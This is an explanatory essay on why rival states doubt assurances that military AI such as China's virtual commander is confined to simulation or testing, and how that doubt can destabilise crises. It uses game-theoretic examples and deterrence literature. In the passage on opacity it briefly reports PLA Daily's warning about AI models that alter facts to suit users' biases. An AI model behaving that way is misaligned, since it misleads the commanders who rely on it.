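# Why states distrust assurances that military AI is used only for simulation or testing, and how that distrust can destabilise a crisis

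## Assurances about military AI and how crises become unstable

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in war games, laboratory research and equipment trials as well as in real operations. An assurance of non-operational use is a declaration by a state or its supplier that an AI system is used only for simulation, research or testing. Rival states can seldom check such an assurance. The doubt does them little harm in quiet times, but in a confrontation they may have only days or hours to decide whether to believe the assurance, and some will plan as though it is false.

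### The virtual commander

In 2024, for example, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on a "virtual commander" that engineers had built at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University. According to Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, the program held supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese armed forces. China does not allow AI to hold that role in its real forces. Chen described the program as "strictly confined to a laboratory" at the college.

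Those words are the reporter's own, and the sentence names no official or engineer as their source, so the assurance in its best-known form does not commit anyone in Beijing. *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) very probably describes the work that Chen had seen, although Chen dates it to May 2024 and the journal issue is dated February 2025. According to the abstract, simulations of joint operations lacked a command element able to make decisions, which made it hard to run experiments on operational plans without human participants. The engineers therefore modelled how a human commander thinks and behaves. The abstract contains no war-game results and no assurance about confinement.

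A careful reader abroad could confirm the authors, the college and the stated purpose, but could not find out which computers ran the program, what networks they joined, whose plans went into the experiments or who read the results. The setting adds to the doubt. The notes to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, an English version of an article by two scholars at the college, say that the university trains the most senior commanders and reports directly to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. *传承抗大精神，锻造智能化尖兵*, a June 2026 report in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), described trainees at the same college using a decision-support system that the college had built. Facing a surprise attack by the exercise's "blue force", they used the system's database of tactics and moved quickly from reconnaissance to a command decision. No published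 source links that system to the virtual commander or rules out shared code.

### Simulation, test and operational use

Simulation means running an AI system in a modelled world, such as a computer war game, where its outputs move no real forces. The virtual commander, as Chen describes it, is an example. Testing means running a system to see how it performs, in a laboratory or on real equipment. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* includes an American example from May 2024, when an AI-flown F-16 fighter carrying the US Air Force secretary flew against a human pilot. The software had been trained in a simulator, and data from real flights was fed back into it. Operational use means using an AI system's outputs in real intelligence, planning, targeting or control of forces. The United States used AI this way to help plan its air campaign against Iran, according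 to *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on Chinese military thinking.

The boundary between simulation and operational use is less clear than the definitions suggest. Xiong and Li (2025), in *Digital twin battlefield*, compare a war-game model with a "digital twin", a running virtual copy of a battlefield. Operators load battlefield data into the war-game model before it runs. The twin starts from a similar model built on historical data, but live data from the battlefield continually correct it. Both are simulations as long as neither is used to move forces. A commander who acts on the twin's forecasts during a battle is using it operationally, even if its code has not changed.

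Real troops can also take part in a simulation. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (张, 李 and 毛, 2026), a report in the official newspaper PLA Daily, describes a drill at the digital training centre of a brigade in China's missile force. The screens showed an unidentified aircraft closing in at 1,000 metres. The commander issued orders from the centre, and jamming and destruction teams at a distant position deployed their equipment while the simulation ran. An accompanying comment described the boundary between training and real combat as "dissolving". PLA Daily prints such pieces partly to encourage the troops, so the phrase is poor evidence of how the brigade has wired its weapons. But it still gives foreign analysts a reason for doubt when Beijing next describes a system as being for training only.

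### Four claims inside one assurance

An assurance that a military AI system is not in operational use may contain up to four claims: the system is not connected to forces, nobody uses its outputs in real planning, it is not ready for use, and the state will not use it later. People tend to hear all four, even though some may be true and others false.

Even if the virtual commander's computer has no link to any military unit, the program could still affect war planning. Its stated purpose is to experiment on operational plans, and EurAsian Times reports that the engineers wanted to test plans as China prepared for conflicts in areas such as Taiwan and the South China Sea. If the PLA would carry out these plans, and staff officers rewrite them after a bad result, then the program has influenced real planning. If the engineers invented the plans for research, then it has not. The public accounts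 do not establish which kind of plans were used. In the missile brigade's drill, by contrast, orders from a training system reached real crews, but the results may not have affected any war plan.

Whether a system is ready for combat does not settle whether a military is using it. Defense One (2025) cites a Taiwanese defence institute on War Skull, a PLA war-gaming system whose second generation dates from 2020. Its value in real combat remains uncertain, because such a system can behave unpredictably in complex scenarios. A Chinese spokesman who called War Skull unready might therefore be telling the truth. Planners could still consult it, since a program too unpredictable to command troops may be good enough to rank options for them. Equally, a government could keep a finished system in the laboratory as a matter of policy.

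The promise about later use is the weakest of the four, because governments and circumstances change. Some Chinese military writers also expect AI's role to grow, contrary to such a promise. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Some predict that AI will first improve human commanders' decisions, then draft whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions from planning through combat. Others insist that humans will stay decisive, so this sequence is one side of a debate rather than a timetable.

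China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019) had already described war-gaming programs as possible groundwork for decision support on the battlefield, though it expected the move from game to combat to be hard. It covered two "AI commanders" that came years before the one Chen called a world first. Prophet 1.0 beat human teams seven to one in September 2017, and Xiao Yi won six to two in April 2018.

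A promise that humans will keep authority over military AI can easily be mistaken for a promise that the AI is used only for simulation or testing. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted PLA Daily articles asserting that a human commander keeps the final decision over AI-enabled operations, or the responsibility for it. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, though part of the rise reflects growth in the paper's overall coverage of AI, which increased about 2.6-fold. Lim treats the repetition as evidence of the PLA's public commitment, not of its sincerity. Even a sincere promise of human authority would not rule out operational use, since a general who approves a war plan drafted by an AI system keeps the final decision while using the system operationally.

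### Three sources of opacity

A military AI system is opaque when outsiders cannot know what it can do, what it connects to or what purpose it serves. This opacity has three main sources.

Official secrecy is the most familiar reason to distrust these assurances. China's military programmes are top secret, as Сизов notes, and researchers rely on what becomes public. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 unclassified PLA tenders related to AI from 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA sought help for operational-level commanders planning a response to major events. In another, it sought simultaneous control of more than 80 airborne assets over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the tenders reviewed had small budgets and deadlines that were often three to six months, which suggests the PLA was buying prototypes. The tenders show what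 the PLA wanted to buy, but not whether a prototype later went to a headquarters. They are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so other researchers have to ask them for the evidence.

The second source is the software itself, which looks the same from outside whatever it does. A satellite photograph can show a missile silo or a new airfield, but it can't show whether a program inside a data centre is being used to play war games or to rank real targets. The two uses differ in where the data come from and who receives the results, and even an inspector standing beside the machine would need to see both to tell them apart.

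Owners cannot fully predict how some models will behave. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that the Chinese military's own newspaper, PLA Daily, urged action against models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, which it described as a "severe threat". According to Puscas's *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, such weaknesses also matter between states, because a malfunction can lead to miscalculation and escalation. Secrecy and look-alike software hide facts that the owner knows, but the owner of an unpredictable model may not know how it will behave and can give an honest assurance that turns out to be wrong.

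### From distrust to danger

A crisis is unstable when the parties see an advantage in acting first, or fear that the other side does. Suppose a government rates the harm it would suffer at 60 if it strikes first, 100 if the enemy does, and zero if it waits and no attack comes. Striking first minimises its expected harm once it thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely. Now suppose it suspects that the rival's laboratory system could direct a faster and more accurate attack, raising the harm from an enemy first strike to 150. The threshold falls to 40 per cent, although the rival has done nothing new. If the rival senses this, it has more reason to fear an attack, and its own estimate of the likelihood of one rises. No government reasons this neatly, and most have strong motives for waiting that the calculation omits, but the suspicion still makes striking first more attractive. Takagi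 found warnings in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, that unmanned weapons raise the risk of unintended first strikes and that fast military operations may outpace political leaders.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and prompt it to respond, and it can build up over years before any crisis. The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, and China Brief links the force's interest in war-gaming partly to that inexperience. To an American planner, the same games can look like rehearsals. US forces have taken up similar tools, and *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a Marine Corps tournament that set humans against AI. Probasco and colleagues found many Chinese requests for technology to detect US naval forces, and they advise Washington to invest in counter-sensing, deception and resilience.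 Each of these steps has a defensive reason but gives the other government more to worry about. An assurance that military AI is used only for simulation or testing is meant to break this cycle, but a state with hostile plans could give the same assurance just as easily.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline, a notification or an exchange of information, meant to make rivals less likely to misread each other, usually without limiting weapons. China might, for instance, notify its neighbours before a large exercise that combines AI simulation with real troops. Puscas uses the term more broadly and counts verification and military constraints among the historical forms. The narrower sense is more useful here because much of the disagreement is over whether such steps help when nobody can check what a state has declared. Probasco and colleagues think binding commitments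 between Washington and Beijing are unlikely, but favour dialogue on the responsible use of decision-support systems to lower the risk of miscalculation.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state's declaration or promise is true. (In engineering, the word instead means checking that a system meets its specification.) How much can be verified depends on the claim. Inspectors could in principle examine cables and network records to learn whether a system is connected to forces. They would have to follow its outputs through a planning staff to learn whether those outputs shape real plans, and few armed forces would allow that. Checking the system's readiness would require test results, which may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. An inspection cannot establish what a government will do later, so a promise about future use needs checks that continue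 while the promise is in force.

There are four views on how to treat assurances that outsiders cannot check. The first is that assuming the worst is reasonable but also dangerous, and the second is that secrecy about military AI is tolerable. Supporters of confidence-building measures expect them to help even without verification, while their critics would believe only verified limits. Deciding between these views depends on four questions of fact: whether AI kept to simulation or testing still affects operations, whether an outsider can tell a test from operational use, whether states have mistaken tests and exercises for attacks, and whether a state can prove its claim without exposing its forces.

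## The view that worst-case assumptions are reasonable and dangerous

A government that plans as though its rival's laboratory AI system were already in operational use may be making its most sensible choice. This is dangerous because the rival reasons the same way, and two careful governments can alarm each other into a confrontation neither wanted. The case for this view rests on the work of three American scholars, the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Jervis and the economist Thomas Schelling, none of whom was writing about AI. The strongest version of the case depends only on each government having secrets and sometimes gaining by lying about them, so it holds even if neither is aggressive or stupid.

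### Why a true assurance teaches a rival so little

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should do better by agreeing beforehand to the terms that fighting would produce. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why they sometimes fail to. Suppose two states are dividing $100. If they fight, each loses $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives them more than that. But if each is certain it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split gives both that much.

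Two states could solve the problem by telling each other the truth about their forces, but both have reasons to mislead. A government may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that the other side does not prepare. The motive to hide is the relevant one for assurances of non-operational use, because a government that had quietly put an AI system into service would like others to think it was still being tested.

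Fearon then lets one state make an announcement, with no penalty for lying, before the other decides how much to demand. Game theorists call this cheap talk. If one particular statement would lead the listener to demand less, every speaker, strong or weak, would make it, and the listener would learn nothing from it. In the model, the listener therefore makes the same demand whatever it hears (unless it picks among demands at random), and the risk of war is the same as if the speaker had said nothing. Fearon's speaker wants to look ready to fight, while a government that describes its AI system as an experiment wants to look harmless, but the reasoning still applies because honest and dishonest governments both gain from making the statement.

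When a state has a motive to mislead, other states discount its true statements along with its false ones. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders knew that Russia had a motive to bluff, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

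Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia suggests why a government may refuse to open its files to prove that a military AI system is used only for simulation or testing. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even, provided it attacked at once. Japan knew more than Russia about the quality of the Japanese army, but the Russians had no reason to believe an unsupported claim about it, and an explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped them prevent it. The owner of an AI system for planning campaigns is in a similar position, because records showing that the system has never been used on a real war plan may also show how the owner's officers think.

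A state can learn from a signal that a dishonest government would be reluctant to send. Most of Fearon's examples, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance, show a willingness to fight, and some raise the risk of war. A government that wants to reassure others about its military AI needs to do something that is easy if the system is used only for simulation or testing, but difficult or impossible if it is used in operations.

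### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show the reasoning. A rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an AI system is in operational use. If the system is not operational, its owner always gives a truthful assurance that it is used only for simulation or testing. If it is operational, the owner gives the same assurance falsely 95 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such owners, 700 would give a true assurance and 285 a false one. The chance that any one assurance is false is therefore 285 in 985, or about 29 per cent, so hearing it lowers the rival's estimate by about one percentage point.

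The dishonest owners have good reason to give the assurance so often. Every honest owner gives it, so staying silent would reveal that an owner is dishonest.

Suppose the owner offers evidence which only 20 per cent of dishonest owners could produce. All 700 honest owners and 60 of the 300 dishonest ones could supply it, so the rival's estimate of the chance that the owner is dishonest falls to 60 in 760, or about 8 per cent.

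The rival has to decide whether to put its forces on alert. If it does not and the system turns out to be operational, it loses 60 by being unprepared. If it raises the alert and the system really was in the laboratory, it loses 10 through the needless alert. For simplicity, a justified alert involves no loss. Alerting then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance that the system is operational exceeds 10 in 70, or about 14 per cent.

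| What the rival has to go on | Estimated chance that the system is operational | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of alerting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information from the owner | 30% | 18.0 | 7.0 |
| The bare assurance | 29% | 17.4 | 7.1 |
| Evidence that is hard to fake | 8% | 4.7 | 9.2 |

The rival stays on alert after a bare assurance but calls the alert off after seeing the stronger evidence. With these figures, a bare assurance would change the decision only for a rival whose initial estimate was between about 14.3 and 14.9 per cent. Evidence can change the decision even if it is far from perfect. A rival starting from 30 per cent would call off the alert as long as a dishonest owner could produce the evidence less than about 39 per cent of the time.

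### From alert to counter-alert

Suppose the assurance was true. The owner knows that its system is in a laboratory, but it sees the rival's forces go on alert anyway. Before the alert, it put the chance that the rival was preparing to attack at 10 per cent. It reckons that a rival preparing to attack would raise its alert 90 per cent of the time, and that a peaceful rival that had been told the truth would do so only 30 per cent of the time. The owner therefore raises its estimate from 10 to 25 per cent. If it faces the same losses of 60 and 10, it puts its own forces on alert too. The rival, which already suspected the owner's AI system, now sees the owner's forces go on alert and has grounds to raise its own estimate above 29 per cent.

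The owner wrongly assumed that a peaceful rival would probably stay calm. In this example a peaceful rival is sure to go on alert, because the assurance has barely changed its mind. An owner that understood this would learn almost nothing from the alert, keep its estimate near 10 per cent and leave its forces as they were.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains why governments make this mistake. Leaders who know they have peaceful intentions tend to assume that others know it too, so they read any alarmed reaction as a sign of aggression. In 1949 a senator asked US Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether a nation not planning aggression had any reason to fear the NATO treaty. Acheson agreed that it had none, and added the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them.

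A recent exchange about AI has a similar pattern, with each side casting the other as the instigator. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), a reporter asked about reports that the US Department of War wanted AI tools to find weaknesses in Chinese power grids. The reporter quoted an unnamed person familiar with the Pentagon's position, who called the plan a response to China. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace.

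An alert may also be hard to stop. The blog Isegoria reproduces an account of the railway mobilisations of 1914, which were so intricate that any pause would have caused confusion. Full mobilisation might have been a prudent precaution against a German attack, but it also threatened Germany.

Thomas Schelling examined this kind of spiral in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

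Schelling's analysis, which also appears as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), is less alarming than the story. In its basic model each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at minus 0.5 and a simultaneous attack at zero. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20 per cent for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80 per cent, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Fear of the other side's fear does not add to the danger in this model. The chance of a mistaken or irrational attack is either high enough to justify attacking or it is not, and rational players who can both see the odds will know which. Fearon notes that Robert Powell, another political scientist, likewise found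 no spiral of mutual fear between rational adversaries.

This is a serious objection to the popular idea that governments frighten each other into war, but it depends on both sides knowing the odds, and opaque AI systems make the odds harder to know. Schelling also found two ways the spiral can still happen. First, nervous people become more likely to shoot as their fear grows, regardless of what they would decide with time to think. Second, even calm governments rely on warning systems that can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. When the danger seems to rise, a careful government accepts more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its adversary has reason to adjust in the same way.

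Two governments would both gain by agreeing to demand more evidence before they act. Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because neither can observe the other's instructions about how much evidence is enough. If an AI system sifts the warning data, those instructions may be a setting in its software.

### Applying the argument to military AI

Jervis thought that the security dilemma would almost disappear if the weapons that protect a country differed visibly from those that can attack others. A line of forts cannot cross a border, so a state that relies on forts usually doesn't alarm its neighbours. AI software gives neighbours no visible sign of whether it is for defence or attack.

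The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre make a related argument in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They write that as military strength shifts into software, leaders may find it harder to judge how strong a rival is, which could raise the risk of miscalculation. They add that AI might instead make this easier by helping intelligence agencies see more of what other states have. They also worry that armed forces will cut short the testing of new AI systems for fear that a rival will field its own first. A false belief that the rival's laboratory system is already in service would add to the pressure to cut testing short.

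General-purpose models make a state's intentions even harder to judge. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that because states can cheaply turn civilian models to military purposes, others find it hard to tell why a state is developing them. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to generate military simulations. An outsider who knows everything about the model still cannot tell whether anyone is using it for more than simulations.

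Even perfect knowledge of a rival's present capabilities would not remove every reason for fear. In Fearon's other explanation for war, a state that is growing stronger cannot commit itself to modest demands later, so its declining rival may choose to fight now rather than accept a worse peace afterwards. German leaders had such fears about Russia before 1914, though Fearon thinks these made war more likely in combination with other causes and did not cause it alone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong essay, applies this reasoning to the race for AI far beyond human ability and predicts a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops it. A promise to keep a military AI system in the laboratory raises the same problem, because no inspection can establish how a state will use the system later. Jervis thinks inspection still helps, because it relieves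 immediate worries and gives warning of future trouble.

Chinese officials share some of these concerns. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) urged major powers to prevent "strategic miscalculation" over military AI. The ministry's submission to the United Nations, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), called for efforts to avoid "misunderstandings and miscalculations".

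On the American side, the concern appears in plans for communication. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risk shortly before the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the proposal as part of the talks leading up to the summit, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026).

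These statements make it plausible that both governments take misreading seriously. They are weak evidence that either one assumes the worst case in its planning, and by Fearon's reasoning a general warning about miscalculation itself carries little information, because a government can issue one whether or not it means it.

### What a crisis changes

A crisis shortens the time for gathering better information. American and Chinese security experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, the targeted government might have minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Evidence that is hard to fake usually takes much longer to collect and judge, so the government would be left with only the other side's assurance.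 *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the speed of AI-enabled warfare could also push leaders from slow deliberation towards snap judgement.

If the rival in the example expects an attack soon, its loss from being unprepared might also rise from 60 to 120. The threshold for going on alert would then drop from about 14 per cent to 7.7 per cent. Even with the stronger evidence, the rival's estimate was 7.9 per cent, just above the new threshold, so it would still go on alert.

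Jervis regards vulnerability of this kind as the main driver of the security dilemma. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait for clear evidence, while one that cannot must react to the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch trouble on the Continent calmly because the sea protected it, but Austria bordered strong powers and would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor's plans were clear.

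Fearon shows how an advantage in striking first shrinks the range of settlements that neither side would gain by breaking. Such settlements exist only if the gap between a state's chance of victory when it attacks first and its chance when the enemy does is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, measured as a share of the value of what they are disputing. Suppose those costs come to 20 per cent. If the chances of victory are 55 per cent for striking first and 45 per cent for striking second, the gap is 10 points and such settlements exist. If leaders come to believe that AI has changed the figures to 65 and 35, the gap is 30 points and none exists. Fearon doubts that leaders often face a situation in which no such settlement exists. Even in July 1914, when many believed strongly in the offensive, concern about striking first came late and competed with the political disadvantages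 of doing so. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other causes of war worse.

A crisis also strengthens the motive to lie. If a false assurance could delay the enemy's preparations by a day, a government might value that day more than its reputation. If every dishonest owner gave the assurance, the rival's estimate would stay at exactly 30 per cent. A desperate owner would also work harder at deception. If it could fake the stronger evidence 40 per cent of the time, up from 20, the rival's estimate after seeing that evidence would be nearly 15 per cent, high enough for it to go on alert. Even an honest owner's assurance from last month could become false, because fear of attack might lead the owner to put the laboratory system into service.

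### Where the argument is weak

Governments do not respond to capability alone, as Jervis points out. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed. An opaque British AI system would be unlikely to put American forces on alert today. The rival's opening estimate of 30 per cent therefore depends on political as well as technical judgement, and better relations could bring it below the threshold without any inspection. Worst-case planning is more natural between the United States and China, which arm partly with each other in mind. But trust can also be a mistake. Jervis recalls that British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

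Nuclear weapons may also make the argument less pressing. Jervis observed that a country sure of its ability to retaliate has no purely military reason to match its rival's every move, and no incentive to strike first in a crisis. In the example, if such confidence cut the harm from being unprepared from 60 to 20, alerting would be worthwhile only above 33 per cent, and the rival would not go on alert even if it had only the bare assurance. The Texas National Security Review article similarly concludes that states that trust their ability to retaliate are likely to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces. It also says that pessimistic accounts generally make strong negative assumptions about the effects of uncertainty, which might instead make leaders more cautious. The worst-case view is stronger where AI threatens to expose the submarines and mobile missiles on which retaliation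 depends.

Secrets and incentives to lie are also far more common than wars. Erik Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Opacity about military AI may make crises more dangerous on average, but it cannot be used to predict which of them will end in war. The theory also cannot establish how often governments have mistaken a test or an exercise for an attack, which is a question for historians.

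Fearon's result about cheap talk applies only when states want opposite things from the conversation. If both governments prefer peace and each would attack only because it expects the other to, they have a coordination problem, which Fearon thinks communication should easily solve. But a government that receives an assurance about AI does not know whether it is in that situation or is dealing with a government that hopes to catch it off guard.

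The damage to a state's reputation if it is caught lying is perhaps the best reason to give its assurance some weight. Fearon allows that announcements can carry information when states deal with each other repeatedly in similar circumstances and have a reputation to protect. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, likewise advises governments to make pledges about AI that would harm them politically, financially or in reputation if they broke them. In the example, the assurance alone would justify calling off the alert only if fear of exposure kept about six in ten dishonest owners from giving it. That is a high threshold when outsiders have so little chance of catching a lie about software, and when the shame would come only after the crisis was over.

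Reputation can do more to make an assurance believable in peacetime, when governments expect to deal with each other for years and defectors or leaked documents have time to surface. It also requires someone whose credibility is at stake. A head of government who publicly states that a named system has no part in real planning risks losing credibility if the statement is false. The newspaper's claim about China's virtual commander doesn't put any official's credibility at risk.

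## The view that secrecy about military AI is tolerable

People who find secrecy about military AI tolerable argue that a government may be in little danger even if it cannot confirm that a rival's AI system stays in the laboratory. The government's missiles may be safe from surprise attack, it may have decades of experience living with secrets, and the rival may not want to fight. These arguments come mostly from writers on nuclear strategy, who do not defend secrecy as such. Some of them want more openness.

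### What Horowitz, Geist and Lin argue

In his 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper on AI and international stability, questions pessimistic assumptions about uncertainty. He sets out the arguments for and against the claim that AI makes nuclear war more likely, and finds too little evidence to choose between them. Both sides may be right at different times. In an early period of hype, people trust a new system more than it deserves. After accidents and disappointments they trust it too little, and with experience their expectations come to match its performance. Horowitz considers the period of hype the most dangerous. He also recommends confidence-building measures, which suggests that he does not think secrecy is harmless.

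In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, takes up the narrower question of whether AI will let one nuclear power find and destroy all of another's weapons, as many strategists fear. He thinks it probably won't, because AI helps the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches, but he still expects it to change deterrence a great deal.

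In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025) of Stanford University describes machine learning as one more way of programming the computers that nuclear forces already use. He believes that states cannot verify limits on military AI and should concentrate on the risks of their own systems. In slides for a talk that year, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he listed a rival's use of AI as a separate problem and set it aside. His advice therefore does not reduce the fear of a rival's AI, which assurances of non-operational use are meant to calm.

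### Uncertainty can restrain an attacker

A government that wants to destroy a rival's nuclear missiles has to be nearly certain of hitting them all. Suppose the rival has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 100 is about 37 per cent. If decoys have lowered the true figure for each launcher to 95 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is below 1 per cent. The attacker cannot know beforehand which figure is right, and if it is wrong, the surviving missiles could destroy several of its cities.

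Geist argues that no amount of computing will settle the matter. Lin (2025) explains why in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book. Sensors fail and enemies plant false information, so the attacker needs a theory of which data to ignore, and that theory cannot come from the data. Many arrangements of forces also fit the same sensor readings. Extra readings rule some of these out, but the work of combining readings grows faster than the available computing power, so the answer may come after the launchers have moved, when it is no longer useful.

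These limits come from theoretical computer science, so they apply to mature AI too. But they are less strict than they sound, because the proof of difficulty covers only the hardest possible battlefield. Lin points out that commanders may usually face easier ones or manage with approximate answers.

The hiding side also knows its own forces better than the attacker does, and can test its decoys in simulated attacks. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) imagine "fog of war machines", programs that would plan decoys and fake radio traffic to confuse an enemy's sensors. Horowitz adds that an attacker would have to track every launcher at once, pass the locations to its weapons and strike before the launchers drove away.

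This argument applies to a government considering an attack, but a government that doubts a rival's assurance about AI usually fears that it is the target. It does not know whether the rival's system would find 50 of its launchers or 99, and a careful planner will prepare for 99. The uncertainty that makes an attacker hesitate can therefore lead the target to keep its missiles ready to fire at the first warning. Geist and Blumenthal themselves predict "a more jittery world", because states that know the enemy is hiding something tend to feel insecure.

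Horowitz argues that armed forces want weapons that work and dislike losing control of them, so doubts about an algorithm may persuade them to keep people in charge of early warning. If he is right, a state with an opaque system is less dangerous than its rival thinks, but the rival can't see that the state is being cautious.

### How secure retaliation has to be

If confidence in their ability to retaliate makes states more careful with AI, states without that confidence should be less careful. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation because they see their nuclear forces as vulnerable. The view that secrecy is tolerable therefore applies much better to rivals that are confident they could retaliate than to those that are not.

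Even the large powers may be less secure than they think. Long and Green found that the United States had considerable success in tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and concluded that retaliatory forces have been "far more vulnerable than most analysts are willing to credit". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large lead in AI could let one power disarm another. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, gives the usual reply that if a strike destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's or China's arsenal, the remaining 5 per cent could still do the United States enormous damage. That is a good reason for a leader not to attack, but it may not reassure a country that stands to lose 95 per cent of its deterrent.

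Secure nuclear forces also do less to calm a conventional crisis. China's virtual commander raises fears of a faster and better-planned conventional attack. Two powers that both feel safe from nuclear attack may feel freer to fight below that level, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the collection that includes Horowitz's article, suggests that the war in Ukraine may be an example. Russia invaded and the West sent Ukraine advanced weapons, but both sides refrained from using nuclear weapons.

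### Secrets that lose their value when shown

Some military secrets have an innocent explanation. A new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, but a cyber weapon may be worthless once the enemy has repaired the flaw it exploits. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call such weapons clandestine capabilities. Their title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will end all life on earth after any nuclear attack, but deters nobody because it keeps the device secret.

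A wholly secret weapon cannot deter, but a clandestine one may stop working once its owner reveals it. In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has other ways of doing the same job and if the rival would struggle to counter it.

American submarine-hunting fits both halves of the argument. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, because it had few other sources of early warning and expected the Soviets to counter the tracking easily. A spy ring revealed the secret to Moscow, which began keeping its submarines nearer home. By the 1980s American officials thought the Soviets would have great trouble building quiet submarines, and they discussed their tracking ability in public testimony to Congress. Long explained in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing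 Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) that they wanted to persuade Moscow that the competition was too hard to win.

An AI system for planning campaigns probably resembles the secrets of the 1960s, because a rival that learned which plans it tends to recommend could counter them by changing tactics, without building anything. Even a state that is telling the truth about how it uses such a system may therefore refuse inspections.

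This changes what a rival should infer from a refusal. In the previous section's example, every honest owner could supply evidence, so any owner that refused was dishonest. If 80 per cent of the 700 honest owners also refuse in order to protect their secrets, the refusals come from 560 honest owners and the 240 dishonest ones that had no evidence to give. After a refusal, the rival's estimate of the chance that the owner is dishonest is therefore still 30 per cent.

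So it would be a mistake to treat secrecy as an admission that a state uses its military AI for more than simulation or testing. But 30 per cent was already more than twice the level at which the rival would put its forces on alert. Green and Long offer governments an excuse for secrecy, but that excuse is not enough to reassure their rivals.

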